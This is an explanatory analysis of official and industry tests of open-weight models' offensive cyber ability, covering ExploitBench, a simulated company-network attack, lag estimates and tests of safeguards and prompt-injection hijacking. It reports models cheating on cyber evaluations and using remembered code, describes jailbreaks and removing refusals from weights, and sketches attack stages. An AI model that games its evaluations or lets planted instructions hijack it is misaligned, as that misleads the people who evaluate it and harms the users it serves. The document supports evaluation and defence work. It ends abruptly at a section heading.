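ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable program, a short description and the patch that fixes it. It must then build the most powerful attack it can. The test measures the ability to exploit known flaws, not to discover new ones. Exploiting known flaws matters because many people are slow to install patches. The work is hard enough that Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

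Many earlier tests counted an attack as successful if it crashed the program. Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 achievements, called flags, across five levels. The table below shows the number of flaws on which each of three models earned at least one flag at each level, based on its best results from three attempts.

| Level | What the model has to show | Flags | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
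|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | It can make V8 run the faulty code | 2 | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering | It can set off the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 | 13 | 27 | 37 |
| Control inside V8 | It can read or change memory within V8's protected area, the sandbox | 4 | 3 | 13 | 35 |
| Control beyond the sandbox | It can find, read or change memory elsewhere in the program | 5 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
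| Takeover | It can redirect the program or run code of its own choice | 2 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

A model earns a flag only when the grading program verifies its success. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The highest flag is for arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

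CAISI scores a model by the percentage of available flags it earns across all 41 flaws. A score of 32% is an average of about five flags out of 16, which is as many as the two lowest levels contain. It does not mean that the model took over the program in a third of the attempts.

CAISI ran ExploitBench with automatic prompts that nudge a model to continue or submit its work. Lee and Brumley found that such prompts affected models differently. With them, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside V8 rose from 13 to 22, while the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its attempts ended in API errors. Testing every model with the same set-up can therefore still favour some over others.

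CTF-Archive is a public CAISI test based on 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. In each challenge, the player has to break into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text. The score is the percentage of challenges the model solves.

PortBench tests ordinary programming. The model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language, and CAISI then runs the new version through tests that the model hasn't seen. The score is the highest percentage of these tests that the new version passes. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private.

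The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the stages of the attack, which include scouting the network, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to another and taking programs apart to see how they work. The attack has 32 steps in nine groups, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model works with Kali Linux, an operating system supplied with hacking tools. A run can produce more text than the model can process at once, so the agent program condenses the earlier history.

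### GLM-5.2 and the closed models

The table below shows CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, three American closed models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | not given |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
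| PortBench | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

These models all score close to 100% on the mathematics test, so it can no longer distinguish between them, and GPQA-Diamond does so only slightly better. The cyber and programming tests show clear differences. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2's standard error, a measure of the random variation to expect in a score, is 0.9 points, so its 17-point gap with Opus 4.8 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The nine-point gap on CTF-Archive is less certain because it is only about twice the standard error of the difference.

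AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI could not tell from the runs whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower on its private programming test than Opus 4.6, which is older than either. Z.ai also claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for coding, which CAISI judged probably true if coding included cyber tasks. On PortBench alone, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored too close together to tell which was better.

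Held-out tests such as PortBench matter because a model may have been trained on a public test's questions or answers. This can happen by accident, since developers collect training text from the internet. SWE-Bench Verified, for example, uses real problems from 12 well-known software projects, and the fixes are public. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on that test but by 36 on PortBench.

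Part of that difference could have other causes. The two tests require different kinds of programming, and Opus 4.8 also falls from 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the public test to 17 points behind on PortBench, the private one. PortBench is good evidence against Z.ai's broad claim about coding ability. It doesn't show that Z.ai trained on the public tests or misreported its scores, and CAISI reproduced the two results it checked.

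Private tests also have a drawback, because neither Z.ai nor anyone else can rerun PortBench to look for mistakes. Anyone can rerun ExploitBench, but Lee and Brumley have published its tasks along with full records of the public models' attempts. A developer could train a later model on these records, and a high score would then be weaker evidence of the model's ability.

### The early test of Kimi K3

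UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch. CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2, but nobody outside Moonshot could yet download Kimi K3. The two agencies say they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they do not describe. They published results from ExploitBench and The Last Ones, but none from CTF-Archive or PortBench. They had to base their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

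Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. A CAISI report two weeks earlier had listed GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same test. The difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores is about three times the standard error in that earlier report, so differences of a few points between official reports deserve caution, even for the same model and test.

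On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the other nine averaged about step 15. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six and seven of ten attempts. In AISI's July comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went furthest, followed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

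NIST updated its page on 12 August without saying what changed. The main findings appear to have stayed the same. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a report on the original version, has the same results for code execution and quotes the same conclusion about weakly defended networks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* also gives one complete run in ten. NIST still calls the assessment preliminary and still bases its overall estimate on one test.

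AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 more fully, on the same basis as GLM-5.2, once Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot did publish them, but AISI's list of blog posts, which runs to late October 2026, includes no later assessment of the model.

The security company Irregular has tested a self-hosted copy of Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it is the first open-weight model Irregular has seen solve a task on CyScenarioBench, the company's set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none. Kimi K3 also made progress on FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real targets, but completed nothing there. Like the official results, these place Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and behind the best closed models. Irregular also addresses AISI's question about why models stall, attributing the remaining gap less to basic cybersecurity knowledge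 than to reliability over long tasks.

These scores may not apply to the next version of a model. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. A newer version can also be more capable. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's cyber ranges.

### How much ten attempts can show

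Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its probability of success is the same in every attempt, the natural estimate of that probability is 10%, but quite different values could have produced the same result. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating uncertainty for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 40%.

This range matters to anyone planning a defence because an attacker can try more than once. An attacker who makes ten attempts, each with probability *p* of success, has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ of succeeding at least once. That is about 18% if *p* is 2%, 65% if it is 10%, and over 99% if it is 40%. The calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is true on the test range. On a real network, a failure may alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed.

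Ten attempts are also too few to rank models that are fairly close. GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten attempts when AISI tested it. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in about 15% of ten-attempt tests, so Kimi K3, with one success, might be as good as GPT-5.5 at finishing the attack. The gap between Kimi K3's one success and the best model's seven is harder to explain by luck, because a gap at least that wide would occur only about 2% of the time if the two models had the same success rate. The average number of steps completed is also useful because it includes progress in failed runs, though the steps vary in difficulty.

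More attempts would narrow the interval. Ten successes in 100 would give an interval of about 6% to 17%. AISI estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a hundred runs would cost $4,600. That is not much for a government institute, but the runs also take time and need a suitable server.

A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. If it had a probability *q* of succeeding on each task, the chance of 41 failures in a row would be (1 − *q*)⁴¹, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 7%. The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%. This limit applies only to similar tasks. All 41 flaws are in one heavily protected program, and a model that always fails there might succeed against a poorly maintained business website.

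### What the tests leave out

Some omissions make the models seem more dangerous than they would be in practice. The Last Ones has no security staff trying to stop the attack and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. Its designers also made sure there was a route to the target, which a real network may not have. The model starts inside the network, so the test doesn't show whether it could have got in by itself. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

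Scores can also be too high because a model has cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to prevent some kinds of cheating, for example by stopping models from reading the grader's secret values from a file.

Other omissions make the models seem weaker. AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance (elicitation), so it thinks its results slightly underestimate the open-weight models. Lee and Brumley's tests show how much the software around a model can affect its results. GPT-5.5 never achieved code execution with their standard program, but did so on one flaw with OpenAI's own coding tool, which also cut the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10. Criminals who download the weights can also train the model on hacking tasks, and a test of the original weights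 can't measure how much that training would help them.

The model also works alone in these tests. A person with some hacking experience might get a model past the step where it stalls, or use it for just one part of an attack. Neither ExploitBench nor The Last Ones measures how much a model would help such a person.

Biology is the biggest gap in subject matter. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber abilities, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 included general science questions, some of them on biology. It also included sensitive biological questions, but for these CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. A detailed but useless set of laboratory instructions could therefore score the same as one that worked.

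## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Agencies express the gap between the best closed and open-weight models as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs equally well on the same tests. A government planning its defences needs this measure because test scores alone don't show how soon open-weight models might catch up. AISI treats the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, security teams can use them to find and fix weaknesses, and the models' developers can watch for misuse. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, criminals can use it without filters or monitoring.

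CAISI and AISI calculate the lag differently. CAISI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, then compares American models with Chinese ones. AISI takes a particular open-weight model and finds the closed model with the most similar results. The two comparisons mostly involve the same models, because the leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight ones are Chinese. CAISI's comparison is also relevant to a political question discussed by Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, about how large a lead over China the United States would want before slowing its own AI development.

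### CAISI's statistical model

A score of 80% means little without knowing how hard the test was, and agencies rarely have results for every model on every test. CAISI handles both problems with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. CAISI gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. The probability *p* that a model solves a task is:

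p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The probability of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. The odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, equal e raised to the power of ability minus difficulty (θ − δ). A given increase in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

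CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. One unit of θ is therefore about 174 points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), and a 200-point increase multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.16. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1, a model 200 points higher has odds of 3.16, or about a 76% chance (3.16 / 4.16).

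That is almost exactly the difference that CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 800 points, and Opus 4.6, at 999. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The formula gives these probabilities for tasks of three difficulties:

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 26% | 61% |
| Medium | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 97% | 99% |

The models differ most on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro usually fails. They all do well on easy tasks, so mathematics tests on which every model gets almost every question right provide little information about the lag.

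CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit a table of results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. The calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five areas (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within an area. CAISI can also use the fitted values to estimate missing results, as it did when it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive.

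CAISI estimates the lag in months by comparing models' scores and release dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fits a straight trend line to each country's frontier models, which it defines as those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The trend lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model trained to reason before answering. The American line is about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

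The random error in this estimate is fairly small. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's score a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American models gained about 460 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or about 54 a month. At that rate, 28 points equals about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests makes a much bigger difference. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would be a lag of only about two months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used private questions. V4 Pro did worse on those two, and on CTF-Archive, than on the tests in DeepSeek's report. CAISI's figure is more convincing, since a developer can choose which tests to publish and may have trained on public questions without realising.

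The formula is also weakened by giving each model a single ability score, which implies that a higher-scoring model is more likely to solve every task. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, despite scoring about 200 points lower overall. CAISI partly avoids this problem by fitting a separate statistical model to cyber tasks. For GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, the two calculations gave different lags. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025, but its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February 2026.

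### How AISI matches models

AISI's July 2026 study compared models' average success rates on 70 short tasks rather than estimating an underlying ability. Each task tested a particular cyber skill, such as web exploitation, cryptography or taking programs apart, and each model had five attempts at every task. AISI has 96 of these tasks but used a subset so that it could include older models.

| Difficulty | Cyber experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
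|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, but little cyber experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest cyber models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also ran all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens each, 20 times the usual limit, and the closest closed models were the same.

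On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, the open-weight models were further behind. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by more than seven months, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the cyber frontier even then.

AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months combines GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test and isn't a margin of error around a single estimate. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks, although the results on its other networks were broadly similar. AISI had found in internal tests that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months. The gap narrowed even though closed models improved rapidly up to February 2026.

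The two agencies' cyber estimates for GLM-5.2 support each other, because the agencies used different tasks and calculations but both found that the closest match was Opus 4.6. This agreement applies mainly to standalone hacking problems, since CAISI's cyber score did not include a test on a simulated company network.

### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the agencies' estimates for models released up to June 2026. The month figures for CAISI's two GLM-5.2 results are based on the release dates of the models that GLM-5.2 matched.

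| Open-weight model | Agency | What it measured | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January–September 2025 | AISI | Cyber | Not given | 6–10 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Four subject areas | None named | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subject areas | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
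| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four subject areas in one score | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

The estimated gap depends partly on the subject tested. In November 2025, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5, which was three months older, and Opus 4, which was between five and six months older. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8% and Opus 4 at 82.2%. On CVE-Bench, a cyber test, it scored 50.5%, against 65.6% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Opus 4. The math scores alone suggest that it trailed by less than three months, if at all, while the cyber scores suggest a lag of more than five months. CAISI gave no overall figure for the lag, but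 concluded that the model was still behind both closed models on cyber and programming tasks that required it to act as an agent.

Even a lag measured only on cyber tasks can cover a narrow range of work. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measured how well a model builds exploits. An attacker also has to find a weakness to exploit, and open-weight models might be closer to the frontier at one of these tasks than at the other.

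AISI's results for both models show that lags tend to be longer on longer tasks. One reason may be that small differences in reliability compound. In a hypothetical attack that requires 32 successful steps in a row, a model that completes each step 95% of the time would succeed about 19% of the time, while one that completes each step 90% of the time would succeed about 3% of the time. Real attacks allow a model to retry a failed step, so the difference would usually be smaller.

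The effort testers put into elicitation can change a model's measured ability by more than the gap between open and closed models. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that models could complete reliably. The Decoder reports that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models were also about 5.7 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks about twice as long at any given time. But when the researchers raised GPT-5.3-Codex's token budget from two million to ten million, the task length it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the usual rate. Testers who gave only closed models the larger budget could make the lag look far longer than it was.

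Giving every model the same budget removes that bias. Because AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models, the true lag could be a little shorter than its estimate. The lag may also shrink after release, since people can keep working on the published weights.

Non-government estimates of general ability fall in a similar range. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, used external data to estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

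Epoch AI's data also show that the gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. This widened the gap in ability between Kimi K2.6 and the best closed model, but it didn't change when closed models had passed Kimi K2.6's score. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 also runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central estimates for both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5. Some of this uncertainty may affect all the models alike, but matching a single pair of models on the index still gives only a rough estimate of the lag.

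### The cost of equal performance

Open-weight models that trail the frontier by several months may still appeal to attackers if they are cheap. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the simulated network, one full-length run with either Opus model cost as much as roughly 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

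CAISI found a much smaller saving because it chose a different comparison. It excluded American models that were much weaker or charged much more per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Their overall scores were similar, at 800 for DeepSeek and 749 for GPT. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input, but less for output and much less for text that the model had already read. Which model was cheaper therefore depended partly on the amount of new input.

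Open-weight models have not always been cheaper than closed models with similar performance. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, GPT-5-mini performed at least as well as the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 and cost about 35% less.

CAISI's comparison is more useful to a business choosing between models of similar ability. AISI's comparison shows how much cheaper a given level of cyber ability has become since a leading closed model first offered it. This matters for misuse because cheaper runs let a criminal make more attempts, though even 71 runs may achieve nothing if a model always gets stuck at the same step.

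### GLM-5.3 and the estimates since September 2026

AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. Early evidence came from GLM-5.3, released in August. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far in an assessment published on 17 September. NIST estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

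Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference is about 1.5 percentage points, and its standard error is about 2.3 points even if every attempt was independent, so this test does not show that Mythos Preview was better.

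GLM-5.3's improvement over earlier open-weight models is clearer. Kimi K3, launched a month earlier, did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws in the official British and American test. Anthropic used a different set-up to test GLM-5.3, which could explain part of the improvement. But Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from a private exploitation benchmark, and it took full control of a program's execution in 4% of them. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did not succeed on any of the tasks.

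Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for previously unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that let a malicious webpage read files on a visitor's computer. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw to combine them into an exploit. This took eight hours, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in API charges. These individual cases can't establish a success rate, but they show what a skilled person could do with these models, which automated tests miss. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to its own Mythos Preview over concerns about misuse, so it had a commercial and reputational interest in the findings. CAISI's separate assessment makes it less likely that Anthropic greatly exaggerated the model's ability.

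Like GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 appears to be further behind on longer attacks with many stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in Irregular's tests it completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test with a partly different set of scenarios. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 is the right comparison, the lag on these attacks was about eight months, twice NIST's overall estimate.

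Irregular also found that code models remember from training may distort tests of how well they find software flaws. Its researchers inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used remembered code. Comparing that code with the altered version could reveal the flaw, even without internet access. This would exaggerate the model's ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software and could make its lag behind closed models look shorter than it is. But closed models also use remembered code, so the effect on the lag depends on which models remember more.

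Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index to estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models, while NIST estimated four. A jump in closed models' cyber scores in early 2026 may explain part of the difference. The models released in April (Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5), four months before GLM-5.3, scored much higher than those released around February (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex), six to seven months before it. If GLM-5.3 matched the April models on one agency's tests but fell slightly short on another's, that small difference in scores could add more than two months to the estimated lag.

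Measuring against a trend line can change the estimated lag even more. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview in August 2026 would be four months behind it but about three months ahead of the trend.

### How much time defenders have

A published lag measures how long open-weight models took to catch up with a past closed model. When CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, it learned how long open-weight models had taken to reach the level of August 2025. A defender in April 2026 needed to know how long they would take to match GPT-5.5, which nobody could measure yet. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which passed the same threshold 4.3 months apart. The gap is clear, but it's less obvious whether to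 count it as the lag when o1-preview passed the threshold or when R1 did.

The same analysis identifies a bias in measuring the lag by the first model that passes a threshold. That model is more likely than others to have had a lucky result. Researchers usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to pass early by luck, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

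The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights two weeks after announcing the model, and the later date is better for measuring how long defenders had to prepare. For a lag of about four months, the choice of date changes the result by around an eighth.

The date from which to measure the gap depends on who has access to the closed model. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had the model for between four and five months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. During that time, companies outside the programme could benefit from others' fixes but couldn't use the model on their own systems.

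Withheld models can also distort the estimate. CAISI's comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only publicly released models. If closed developers stopped releasing their strongest models, open-weight models could eventually pass every public closed model, and the measured lag would disappear even though the companies' unreleased models might still be far ahead. An agency with access to those models could measure the larger lead, but that lead would help defenders only if they could use the models too.

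An average lag can also hide the fact that an open-weight model has already caught up in a dangerous skill. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, but the model built complete exploits on ExploitBench almost as often as Mythos Preview. Owners of systems exposed to that kind of attack had no time left to prepare once Z.ai published the weights.

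## Testing safeguards that users can remove

The lag shows when people can first use an ability without a developer monitoring them. How easily they can misuse the model depends partly on how often it refuses harmful requests. Testers measure this by sending it such requests and counting the refusals. The result applies to every user of a closed model, but for an open-weight model it applies only to users who leave the weights unchanged.

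CAISI calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound because they measure how easily people can misuse the model through prompts alone. The option to edit the weights can only make misuse easier, since users can always leave them unchanged. For example, if a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, someone who only types prompts gets ten answers, while someone who first edits out the refusals might get all 100.

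CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and gave no reason. Counting refusals on such a copy would reveal little, because the edit is meant to remove them. Measuring how capable the copy remains would be more useful, since clumsy editing can damage a model. Kumari reports that when Anthropic weakened the refusals of the later GLM-5.3, the model still performed most of its normal tasks. The omission probably has little effect on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, because CAISI found that the unedited model didn't refuse to develop exploits.

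### Requests with and without a stated purpose

CAISI's cyber safeguard test has 30 single-message requests for attack ideas, malicious code, help with sabotage and ways to evade common defences. Many questions about hacking are legitimate, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Other AI models judged whether each response fully complied. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests.

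CAISI repeated the test with 30 publicly available jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests. CAISI also checked how many relevant keywords each response contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless. The most effective jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses less detailed. But developers can train a model to resist public jailbreaks, so these results don't show how GLM-5.2 would handle new ones.

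GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on practical tasks. CAISI gave it ten from ExploitBench and counted how many messages, out of a possible 300, it completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks are a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of accepting ten in a row (0.75¹⁰). However, GLM-5.2 could have refused at any point during these long tasks.

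These tasks are not presented as openly malicious. A security team might want the same exploit to judge how urgently it needs to install a patch. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks. The safeguards mainly stop people who state a criminal purpose, which criminals have no reason to do.

For biology, CAISI used a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models, with or without a jailbreak, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards on, including any filters for particular subjects, and GLM-5.2 without any. This comparison fairly reflects what people get from a closed service and from downloaded weights, but it doesn't separate the effect of the filters from the effect of how each developer trained its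 model.

### Attacks that harm the user

CAISI also tested whether an outsider could turn GLM-5.2 against its user. An AI agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers, and a message may contain instructions meant for the agent, such as an order to send private files to the attacker. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it. The user is the victim of hijacking and wants the safeguard to work, unlike in ordinary misuse, where the user is the attacker and the safeguard is an obstacle.

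People who run an open-weight model have no motive to remove its resistance to hijacking, so tests of the published weights are more informative about hijacking than about refusals. But users can still weaken that resistance by accident. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe when released. A company that adapts GLM-5.2 therefore can't assume that CAISI's results still apply to its version.

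In CAISI's private test, HijackEval, agents work with invented emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office. CAISI planted attacks in all three kinds of data, using four malicious tasks and 31 publicly available attacks. It used one set of scenarios to find the most effective attack for each model, task and kind of data, then measured that attack's success rate on another set. Using the same scenarios for both steps would have exaggerated the success of attacks that had worked by luck. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

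Developers can prepare for publicly known attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model. It ran this search five times, with only one malicious task and one kind of data. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. The closed models again had their system-level safeguards on, which may account for some of their advantage.

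### Why SaferAI found no refusals

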